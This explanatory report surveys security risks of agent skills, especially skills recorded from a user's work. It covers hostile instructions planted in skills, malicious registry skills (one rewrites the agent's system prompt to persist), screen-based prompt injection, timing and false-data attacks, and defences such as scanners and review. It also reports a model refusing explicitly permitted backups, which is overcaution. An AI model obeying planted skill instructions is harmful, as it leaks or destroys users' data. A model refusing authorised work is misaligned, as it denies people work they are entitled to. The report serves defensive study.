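A skill that was clean when the model wrote it can become hostile if someone edits the file. Anthropic lets users edit and share recorded skills like any other skills, and a Team organisation can make a skill available to all its members. If an employee shares her expenses skill, her colleagues receive a text file in which a step someone added later looks just like one she recorded.

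### How an agent loads a skill

Agents usually load a skill in stages. When a session starts, the software adds each skill's name and short description to the system prompt. If a task seems to match the description, the agent opens the main file and follows its instructions, which may point to further files or scripts. Because the agent reads the description even in sessions where it never uses the skill, hostile text there could in principle affect unrelated tasks, although Anthropic limits the description to 200 characters.

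Scripts add a different risk because of the access they get. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of public skills, notes that installing a skill for a coding agent typically gives the skill all the privileges of the user's account.

Teaching an agent to ignore instructions in web pages or emails doesn't help much against a hostile skill, because the agent is supposed to follow skills. It has to work out which of the skill's instructions are hostile.

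### Harmful instructions and ambiguous ones

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing how agents handle hostile instructions in skills. The researchers added such instructions to 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. Thirty of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files. Another 41 were contextual, meaning they could be legitimate in one setting and harmful in another. Pairing the instructions with realistic tasks produced 202 test cases, 76 plainly harmful and 126 contextual.

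One skill for making presentations includes a contextual instruction to back up every edited file to a central server. The agent should follow it if the user's company runs the server, but if a stranger does, following it leaks every presentation the user edits. Reading the skill more carefully doesn't help, because the text doesn't show who owns the server or whether the company has approved it.

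The researchers therefore ran each contextual case in three ways: with no policy, with a system-prompt policy that forbade the action, and with one that permitted it. The agents worked in isolated containers, and a judge model checked their output and a log of their commands to see whether they had carried out the added instruction.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, permitted |
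|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

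A high figure in the last column is good because the agent had permission. The contextual rates come from the paper's detailed results. The main text gives higher rates, from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash with no policy, and doesn't explain the difference. The detailed results cover 221 cases (82 plainly harmful and 139 contextual), slightly more than the benchmark's stated 202.

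The results for plainly harmful instructions are the most worrying because no company policy could justify following them. Five of the eight models still followed them more than 40% of the time. Newer versions of all eight may do better, but a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, although Gemini 3 Pro did better than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku's low rates may partly reflect weaker ability, since it completed only 64.8% of the users' own tasks in the contextual tests without a policy, compared with 96.1% for Opus.

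A policy forbidding the action helped every model in the table, though it made little difference for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which isn't in the table, followed the forbidden instructions slightly more often with the policy than without it.

Opus 4.5, by contrast, carried out only 1.4% of the permitted actions, fewer than when it had no policy. In one case it refused to run a set-up script and described the policy as malicious. If a company backs up its files to an outside server as a normal practice, an agent that behaves this way would keep skipping that step. A low attack success rate can therefore come partly from refusing legitimate work.

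A model that reviews skills before use faces the same difficulty. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and only 4.4% of the altered ones. It recommended none of the altered skills even when the researchers added a policy that authorised the extra instruction.

### Where the attacker writes in the skill

The figures in the table come from instructions that the attacker wrote into the main text of the skill. When the attacker could also add a script, average success rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without checking it.

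Adding a hostile sentence to the skill's description also helped the attacker. Across three models, it raised the rate from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy. With a policy that forbade the action, the rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, which cancelled most of the policy's benefit.

Testing each instruction only once probably understates the danger. Schmotz and colleagues also tried 36 plainly harmful instructions at five places in a skill. At least one of the five attempts succeeded for 38.9% of the instructions with GPT-5.2 and 66.7% with Sonnet 4.5. This test used different cases and a different judge, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the single-attempt rates, but repeated attempts clearly help an attacker. The wording of the user's task made little difference.

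These agents worked mainly with files and commands, so the rates could differ for an agent that clicks through an expenses website. Recorded skills may be especially hard to judge because they exist to capture procedures that outsiders don't know. A step that emails a copy of each receipt to a travel agency would be normal at some companies and a leak at others. The employee who made the recording would know that she never sent such an email, but a colleague who installs her skill and the agent that runs it would have only the text to go on.

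### A test of answers rather than actions

In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) tested whether a hostile skill file can make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. They asked seven open-weight models 270 prohibited questions each. With a harmless file, the models gave forbidden answers 0.5% of the time on average. With the hostile file, the average rose to 44.8%, and rates for individual models ranged from 13.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 68.9% for Gemma 4.

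The result is fairly convincing because the models rarely gave forbidden answers when they were given the harmless file. However, the researchers used an automatic classifier to identify forbidden answers and hadn't yet checked its labels against human judgments. They also tested only one simple agent.

The 45% average in *Poisoned Skills* is not comparable with the rates in SKILL-INJECT. *Poisoned Skills* counted a success when a model gave a forbidden answer in a single reply, whereas SKILL-INJECT counted one when an agent carried out an action, often in the middle of a longer task. The hostile file was the whole system prompt in *Poisoned Skills*, while the hostile instruction in SKILL-INJECT was usually one item in a long file of useful guidance. The studies also tested different models, so their rates don't show which attack is more dangerous.

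The harm also falls on different people. An employee with an altered expenses skill could lose her files without asking for anything unusual. The attack in *Poisoned Skills* matters only when someone asks a prohibited question, which is unlikely during an expense claim.

Results differed widely between models in all the studies. The highest rate for plainly harmful instructions in SKILL-INJECT was about eight times the lowest. The same skill could therefore be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, which matters when colleagues share a skill but use different agents.

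### Malicious skills in public registries

Attackers have already published many hostile skills. Most of the evidence comes from registries, which are public websites where people share skills for others to install. Estimates of how many are malicious depend heavily on which registry the researchers examined and how they checked its skills.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports on an audit of every skill on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. A researcher validated each finding. Around the same time, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned ClawHub for the security company Snyk and manually checked some of the flagged skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills from two other registries and ran the suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries, and two of its authors reviewed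 every skill their tool flagged.

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.3% |

Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, yet their counts of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than four. One reason is that Snyk's team didn't have time to review everything its scanner flagged. Snyk found at least one critical problem in 534 skills but confirmed only 76 as malicious.

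A few attackers also account for much of the total. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, and Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of theirs to one attacker. The proportion of malicious skills in a registry can therefore change quickly. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the proportion had fallen to about 8%.

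Scans can greatly overstate how many skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues' first scan flagged 4,287 skills, of which 762 did something suspicious when the team ran them. Manual review confirmed 157, fewer than 4% of those first flagged. Reading an access key, for example, could be theft or a normal part of logging in to a service. But the confirmed count could be too low, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and some harmful behaviour may take longer to appear.

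The researchers established what each malicious skill would do, but in most cases they don't know who installed it or whether it harmed anyone.

### How close the evidence comes to confirmed harm

The largest case became public in August 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the skills of a real project, Paperclip, and published them under a similar name on the registry skills.sh. The copies were harmless when they appeared on 5 July, and they had built up installs and a reputation by the time the attacker made them dangerous on 11 July. A related skill imitated Browser Use, a tool for agents that operate web browsers.

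The altered skills directed agents to download and run software that stole passwords and access keys. By 2 August, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the group. This differs from the number of victims because the counter doesn't identify unique users, many of the skills referred to one another, and some people presumably installed the harmless versions. Zenity Labs confirmed the theft in its own isolated tests but doesn't know how many people lost anything. Someone probably did, given how widely the skills spread. The companies hosting the skills removed them within 12 hours of the report, though copies may remain on users' computers.

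Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had failed to block between February and May 2026. Three delivered software that steals data, or were built to do so. A fourth offered financial advice but sent users to products through links that paid its author, and the fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet.

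These two skills come closest to confirmed harm, because Unit 42 says their authors used them for financial gain, but it doesn't name any victims or say how much they lost. The advice skill is a real example of the contextual problem. Many honest websites earn money from links, so an instruction to use one doesn't by itself show that the advice is dishonest. ClawHub has since deleted all five skills.

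In June 2026 AIR, a company that sells security products, published a harmless skill to test how registries vet submissions. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own account, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that the skill linked to outside material, which AIR replaced after the checks. The test exposed a real weakness, but it wasn't a criminal attack.

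Zenity (2026) announced dozens of malicious skills on the same day as a free service for detecting them. That commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong. One skill had more than 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months. Another contained instructions for the agent to change its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Once the agent had done this, deleting the skill file would leave the attacker's instructions in the system prompt.

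None of these incident reports mentions a skill made from a recording of a person's work. That is only weak reassurance, because much of the research took place before OpenAI and Anthropic released their recorders in June and July. Attackers who publish their own skills also have little reason to record anything, since they can write the file directly or copy a popular skill. Investigators might not recognise a recorded skill if they found one, because it is the same kind of file as any other skill.

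## What can a hostile or changed screen do while a skill runs?

A skill with nothing hostile in it can still go wrong because the agent acts on whatever is on the screen when it replays the skill. Often the cause is innocent. The expenses site may have moved a button or added a cookie notice, or part of the page may still be loading when the agent clicks. An attacker who controls part of a page can cause many of the same problems on purpose.

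### Moved buttons, new dialogs and different defaults

Macro recorders use fixed replay. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes this approach as stable for repetitive tasks but lacking an understanding of the interface and the user's intent. If a redesign puts "Delete draft" where "Submit" used to be, the replay clicks "Delete draft" and moves on to the next step. Wang and colleagues call this open-loop control, meaning that the replay gets no feedback and so can't correct itself.

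*EchoPath* (2026) records what was on the screen before and after each action, so a later replay doesn't have to assume that the same raw coordinates still point to the same thing. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), which repeats a workflow the user has demonstrated once, adds recovery and validation steps. It still needs the same machine and similar window layouts, and its developers warn that their results don't show that it can handle arbitrary redesigns.

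In model-guided replay, the agent reads the skill and the current screen, then decides what to do. It will usually find a "Submit" button that has moved, but it might mistakenly click "Submit feedback" instead, or accept the terms in a dialog that the demonstrator never encountered. It may also behave differently on two visits to the same page, which makes its mistakes harder to reproduce than a macro's.

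Both methods can fail when users' forms have different defaults. Suppose the expenses form already had "Company card" selected when the employee made her recording, so she had no need to click it and the recording contains no such step. If a colleague's form opens with "Personal card", a macro will submit his claim with the wrong setting, and so may an agent whose skill doesn't mention the field. *Can Agents Work for Everyone* (2026) notes that robustness studies have focused on artificial or temporary changes and paid little attention to lasting differences between users' interfaces. As a result, there is little evidence on how often a shared skill would fail in this way.

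Researchers have given temporary changes more attention. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without interference such as pop-ups, late loading and inconsistent labels. Six used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8. Each program had three attempts at each task and passed if any attempt succeeded.

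All seven agents did worse with interference. The best one, Self-Operating Computer, completed 71.4% of tasks, down from 85.6%. AppAgent, which operates phones, dropped from 40.0% to 8.6%. The effect depended on the type of interference.

| Type of interference | Example | Relative drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A delay or an interruption | 35.3% |
| Meaning | Ambiguous or contradictory text | 26.7% |
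| Behaviour | A control that responds unexpectedly | 23.1% |
| Appearance | A control that looks different or is partly hidden | 16.0% |

Changes in appearance, which can easily break a macro, did the least damage here. They still changed how the agents worked, and the agents often reached the same result by a quite different route.

Interference also made the agents less safe, even though no attacker was involved. With Claude Computer Use, the share of runs that included an unsafe action or consequence rose from 1.4% to 21.4%. Some of the interference was deceptive, such as fake search bars. Each run was limited to ten steps, so an agent that spent several of them closing pop-ups may have run out. None of the agents was following a skill, and having one might have helped them recover.

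### A change between the look and the click

An agent takes a screenshot, works out what to do, and then clicks. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2. UI-Mate's agent averaged 216 steps on long office tasks. With an average delay of 6.5 seconds per step, there would be about 23 minutes in total when the screen could change without the agent noticing.

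Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an exact condition for when such a change causes an error:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u its state when the agent acts, and a the chosen action. Bind(a, s) is the control or value that a refers to when the page is in state s. The page must have changed between the check and the action (s_c ≠ s_u), and the change must have altered what the action refers to (Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)). An advertisement that loads at the bottom of the page meets only the first condition. One that pushes "Pay now" into the spot where "Cancel" was meets both if the agent clicks by position.

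The team tested ten open-source agents on nine pages it had built and five real websites. An attacker in this setting only needs to control a page that the agent visits. Some tests changed the layout, and others changed a value, for example by raising a ticket price from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit had decided to buy. A third group involved things that expire, such as one-time passwords. Every agent failed at least one of the three types of test, and most failed all three.

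Agents that clicked on screen coordinates failed the layout tests. Those that identified controls through the page's underlying structure often passed, because if a control disappeared, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else. An agent can find a button that moved before the screenshot, but its coordinates are out of date if the button moves afterwards. This would explain why the coordinate-clicking agents tested by Wu and colleagues coped fairly well with changes in appearance. Neither way of clicking helps if the button stays in place but the price beside it changes.

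Xu also tested attacks by a program already running under the user's account. In one, the program covered the intended button after the agent took its screenshot. This redirected the click in all 45 trials with Opus 4.6 but in none with Qwen3.6-plus, which clicked slightly outside the covered area. An attacker who can run programs on someone's computer has many simpler ways to do harm, so a hostile web page is probably the bigger concern for most users.

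### Instructions planted on the screen

Indirect prompt injection doesn't require careful timing, because the hostile text can stay on a page until an agent reads it. Even a skill with nothing malicious in it can lead the agent to that text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A recorded expenses skill creates a similar risk whenever it opens a supplier's invoice.

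Three benchmarks measure how often agents give in to planted content:

- Liao, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *RedTeamCUA*, combined test websites with a working desktop in a virtual machine. Many tests began at the point where the agent met the hostile content, so that getting lost on the way couldn't look like resistance.
- Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, rebuilt five services, including Amazon and an email client, and put visible hostile prompts in pop-up advertisements, chat messages and emails.
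- Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMA-SafetyBench*, added forged alerts, dialogs and notices to what nine models saw during ordinary tasks.

| Study | Test cases | What counted as success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 864 | The agent completed the attacker's task | 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.6% for OpenAI's Operator |
| Cao and colleagues | 306 | At least two of three judge models agreed that the agent had completed the attacker's task | Up to 51% on some platforms for agents with full access to the computer, and up to 100% for browser-only agents |
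| Cui and colleagues | 1,083 | In screen-based tasks, the model chose to click inside the attacker's target | 14.4% to 84.7% on desktop tasks, 22.0% to 62.5% on web tasks |

These rates are now mostly of historical interest. Even the most recent benchmark, published in October 2026, tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which have since had several successors. The studies still help explain what makes an agent follow a planted instruction, and what a reader can miss when the rate is low.

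An attack can fail because the agent isn't capable enough to complete it, rather than because the agent resists it. *RedTeamCUA* found that agents tried to carry out the attacker's task in as many as 92.5% of cases but often couldn't finish it. Cui and colleagues found a similar gap on desktop tasks, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the attacker's target 42.6% of the time, but the forged message changed its aim or disrupted its work in 79.0% of cases. In one test, a model generated a plan to click "AUTHORIZE" on a fake dialog and then missed the button. A more capable agent would hit the button, so improvements in ordinary computer use could make attacks more successful unless resistance improves too.

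The rates in *MMA-SafetyBench* also depend partly on its prompts. Some included instructions to handle dialogs without asking the user and to trust what appeared on the screen. When the researchers removed these instructions and told models not to give on-screen messages special priority, the average rate fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%, so the prompts don't explain most of the problem. The test also recorded only where the model chose to click, without carrying out the click or checking for actual damage.

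In *VPI-Bench*, agents were about as likely to comply with a hostile prompt whether it appeared early or late in the task. They were more likely to comply when the attacker's task resembled the user's. During an expense claim, for example, a message about payment details would fit in better than one about deleting holiday photographs.

Some older attacks used specially altered images instead of readable text. Many of these largely fail when the surrounding page changes, as real pages do, but attacks designed for changing pages work better.

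### False data in place of instructions

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study an attack in which the attacker posts text, such as a product review, and the agent mistakes part of it for information supplied by the website itself. The agent continues with the user's task but works from false data. Many defences try to stop an agent from treating outside text as an instruction, but this attack can work without the agent doing so.

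In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarize product reviews. The agent misread a hostile review as a description of one of the page's buttons, so when it tried to open more reviews, it clicked "Buy Now" instead. The researchers got this kind of attack to work on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the agent Nanobrowser. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels page elements with random codes that an outsider can't easily predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

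When the researchers tested six models directly on web-page data, the false-data attack's success rate ranged from 33.3% to 100%. Against agents with strong defences, ordinary instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. An agent with an excellent score on a standard injection test could therefore still be easy to mislead with false data.

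This is a particular concern for saved procedures, because the agent looks for the information specified in the skill and acts on it. An expenses skill might include the step "enter the total from the invoice". If the agent mistakes a line written by the supplier for the total the expenses system has approved, it can complete every step and still claim the wrong amount.

### What companies report for current models

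The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts.

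If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. The actual rise was much slower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was persistently vulnerable to others.

Later results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026. In a more general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rates for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%.

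Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing what fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about the company's own alignment tests, cautioning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

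OpenAI's public results are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack arrived directly in a chat but did worse when the attack came through tools and outside content, as it would for an agent replaying a skill. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when acting as an agent, but a user's harmful request is a different problem from hostile text on a page. Computer-use rates comparable to Anthropic's are hard to find for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

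Replay can give an attacker many chances. If a thousand employees each use the same expenses skill once a month, the agent reads a hostile line on the site a thousand times a month. The same model will often respond to the same text in the same way, so these chances aren't independent. But the date, amount and screen layout vary a little between runs, and the attack has to work only once.

### Ordinary requests that end in harm

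An agent can cause harm even when the user's request is innocent and nobody has planted an instruction. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, study this with OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks whose instructions all sound harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a fake login page, a scam email or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the agent creates the danger by doing what the user asked, for example by forwarding a document to someone outside the company without noticing that it contains passwords.

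The researchers counted only concrete harm, so an agent that visited a fake login page failed only if it submitted the user's details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in about 48%, while most of the other agents exceeded 90%. The rates dropped substantially when the researchers rewrote the requests to make the harmful purpose explicit, so the models could recognise many of these dangers when someone pointed them out.

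Each agent tried every task three times, and the figures count a task as harmful if even one run was harmful. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rate of harm in a single run was therefore between about 35% and 73%. The researchers chose the tasks because they were dangerous, so the results don't measure how often harm would occur in a normal working day. The 50 pop-up tasks used messages written to mislead the agent, so they resemble an attack more than an accident.

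The most useful finding for replay is that the models' safety training mainly took effect in the first few steps and rarely later. Many skills begin with several routine steps, such as signing in and opening a form. If the danger appears at step 20, the agent may no longer be checking for it.

When GPT-5 divided each task into subtasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to carry out, the rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. The researchers found that the subtasks hid the harmful purpose of the whole task. A skill also divides a job into small steps, so it could plausibly have a similar effect if the agent concentrates on the current step. But the effect may be weaker because the agent can normally read the whole skill and the user's request, which Sonnet couldn't do in that test.

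### Does a learned procedure make an agent easier to divert?

There are good reasons to think a skill would help an agent stay on course. It describes the task and the expected result, so an unexpected request to email a file stands out more. It can also shorten the route, as BrowserBC's skills did, so the agent should see fewer pages that could contain hostile text. An agent without a skill has to explore, and may follow instructions on a page because it doesn't know what else to do.

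Restricting an agent to the recorded steps would give more protection, because on-screen instructions would affect it almost as little as they affect a macro. But the agent couldn't adapt to legitimate changes, which probably explains why BrowserBC's agent did worse under such a rule.

But a skill can also help an attacker, because it makes the agent's route predictable. An attacker who controls one page on that route knows roughly what the agent will be doing when it arrives, and can write an instruction that resembles the expected next step. Agents in *VPI-Bench* were most likely to follow instructions of this kind. A line in the skill such as "close any pop-ups and continue" may help with cookie notices but also encourage the agent to click through a forged warning. And an agent trained to trust the screen over the demonstration, like UI-Mate's, could accept a false on-screen notice of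 a new procedure.

How much a detailed skill helps probably depends heavily on the type of attack. It should help most against instructions unrelated to the task and least against false data, because an agent given false data can follow the procedure exactly and still act on the wrong value. Choi and colleagues conclude that, for the same reason, defences in which an agent makes a plan and then sticks to it don't prevent their attack.

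No published test seems to compare the same agent with and without a learned procedure under the same attack, so it is unclear whether skills make agents easier or harder to divert. A fair comparison would keep the model, pages and hostile content the same and change only whether the agent had the skill. It would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent that ignored every unexpected message would look safe but would miss genuine ones, such as a notice that the company had changed its expenses policy.

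## Which checks help before a skill is saved or shared?

Keeping hostile or private material out of a skill is easier than dealing with it on every replay. People and software have several chances to catch it between the start of a recording and a colleague's installation of the skill. Researchers have tested scanners on thousands of finished skills, but have done much less work on the checks closest to the recording.

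### Capturing less and removing secrets

The first check is to close unneeded windows before recording, so that a chat message on the screen can't accidentally leak a colleague's secret or plant an attacker's instruction. This doesn't keep out documents that the task requires, such as the supplier's invoice.

A recorder could also save less data, though this would make the skills somewhat worse. In *Work2Skill*, skills made from incomplete recordings were worse, but written descriptions of the actions still worked better than raw video, so a recorder may not need to keep images. *Work2Skill* measured only how well the skills worked, and there seems to be no published figure for how much private or hostile material is kept out by recording less.

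Removing secrets afterwards is less dependable. *Work2Skill*'s software has no check for passwords, account numbers or customers' names. It relies on the model to replace personal details, but the model can miss some, as it did when it left Scranton in the restaurant skill.

A filter can recognise an access key by its format, but some leaks are harder to detect. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) cites a study of leaked credentials in skills in which 76.3% of cases required analysing the text and code together. A filter that reads each file separately would probably miss many of these. If the filter runs only on the finished skill, the model that wrote the draft has already received the secret. Redaction also does little against an attacker's instructions, because they needn't contain any secrets.

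### Telling the user's actions from text on the screen

A model that kept only the steps matching a click or keystroke would drop a supplier's hidden instruction, but it would also drop any genuine rule that appeared only as text. Even a list of actions contains some text written by outsiders, because the website's owner chooses the button names.

One compromise would be to label each line of the draft with its source and ask the user to confirm any line that came only from the screen. *Work2Skill*'s links between actions and images could supply some of the data for these labels. No published test seems to measure how well this kind of labeling works.

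The closest evidence comes from agents' trajectories. Chen and colleagues planted a behaviour at one point in otherwise clean records, without tying it to the task's outcome. The model still wrote it into the skill in 8 of 25 trials, compared with 25 of 25 for the full attack. Models evidently discard some stray material without being told to, but they miss it far too often to be relied on.

### What a reviewer can judge from the text

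A skill can pass *Work2Skill*'s final checks and still be wrong, because they cover its format and whether the agent reread it. An expenses skill that charges every claim to cost centre 4410 would pass. So would one that sends receipts to a stranger, because the program checks whether the agent opened the skill file, not whether it noticed anything odd. The researchers had to run the skills on later tasks to learn whether they were any good.

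Anthropic suggests testing a skill by trying several prompts that should trigger it and confirming that Claude loads it. This test has a similar gap, because a poisoned skill would load just as reliably.

A human reviewer can do better, especially the person who made the recording. She should recognise a step she never performed, but she is less likely to notice that something is missing, such as a spending limit. A colleague can judge the skill only from its text.

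There is very little research on how well people check a skill before saving or sharing it. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) notes that earlier safety audits largely ignored whether users understood the skills. It studies whether an ordinary, honest skill contains enough information for a user's first check of what it can do.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) comes closest to a user study of security review. Wen, Chinn and Bai gave cybersecurity students three useful skills with harmless scripts but risky instructions or settings. One skill, for example, let the agent act without asking for consent each time. The students wrote a recommendation, ran a scanner, and then decided whether to approve the skill, require changes or reject it.

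The students needed guidance to look beyond the code to what they would be authorising the agent to do. Afterwards, the 11 who answered both surveys felt more confident about evaluating skills. But the surveys didn't measure how many risks the students found, and people often overestimate their own security awareness. An office worker deciding whether to save a skill probably needs this guidance too, since even students on a security course did. No study seems to have planted a hostile step in a recorded skill and counted how many users caught it.

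### What scanners catch

There is far more evidence on scanners than on any other check. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers generated most of the malicious skills and kept only those whose harmful behaviour occurred in an isolated test environment. The table shows six of the configurations.

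| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

None of the checks both catches most attacks and rarely raises false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that the same action can be normal in one skill and an attack in another, depending on whether the skill's stated task justifies it. Scanners that look for known malware are also poorly suited to detecting attacks written in plain English.

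Such sentences are probably the main concern for recorded skills, which may contain no code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in instructions, and Cisco's fixed rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, so they can be detected, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

The choice of test set can greatly change how well a scanner appears to work. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of 703 malicious skills that real attackers had published, because most of them delivered conventional malware. Results also depend on how researchers count alerts. In a separate test of 140 skills, Truong-Le and colleagues found that Cisco's default scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones, far more of both than in *MalSkillBench*. They counted a skill as flagged if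 it triggered any alert, which probably explains much of the difference.

False alarms are a serious burden when malicious skills are rare. If a company scanned 1,000 skills, ten of them malicious, Cisco's scanner would catch about nine of the ten and also flag about 545 harmless skills, at the rates in this smaller test. A reviewer who finds one real problem in about every 60 alerts may well stop reading the alerts carefully.

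Running the skill in a sandbox helps. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system in which an agent tries out each skill in a sandbox, where dangerous actions are recorded but not carried out. When their model read only the skill, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. With the sandbox evidence, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding the results of fixed rules raised the number caught to 68 with no extra false alarms. Nobody had independently checked some of the skills labeled harmless, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be correct. A recorded skill would also be harder to test this way, because the sandbox would need a working copy of the company's expenses site.

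Scanners are also weak at checking images. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 skills with hostile instructions hidden in their pictures. Each scanner flagged between 2.8% and 11.1% of these skills, and a slightly larger share of the clean versions. The scanners mainly examine text and code, so they could miss instructions in screenshots that a skill keeps from a recording.

### Requiring support from several people

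When a system learns from many users, it can check where a practice came from before adding it to a skill. Chen and colleagues piloted one such check, the provenance-diversity gate. A new practice passes only if records from at least three users and three clusters support it. A cluster is a group of records that seem to share an origin, such as several fake accounts run by one person. The gate also rejects a practice if one source supplies most of the support, and it penalises records whose wording is too similar.

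The researchers tested the gate on an attack that had planted a data-leaking behaviour in all 25 trials. All the hostile records came from one cluster, and the gate blocked the behaviour every time. The rule almost guarantees this result, since one cluster can never count as three. The test shows that the gate works as designed, but not that it would stop an attacker who makes fake accounts look unrelated. It also assumed that the system had already grouped the records correctly, which may be the hardest part in practice.

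Little is known about how much legitimate learning the gate would block. It accepted the one legitimate practice the researchers tried, which had support from five varied sessions. But it would presumably reject a useful method that only one specialist knows, or one that a single employee demonstrates most often. It might also reject a method demonstrated by three colleagues who follow the same company template, because their records look alike. A skill made from one person's recording could never pass, so products such as Anthropic's recorder would need a different rule for private skills and could apply this one, at most, to sharing.

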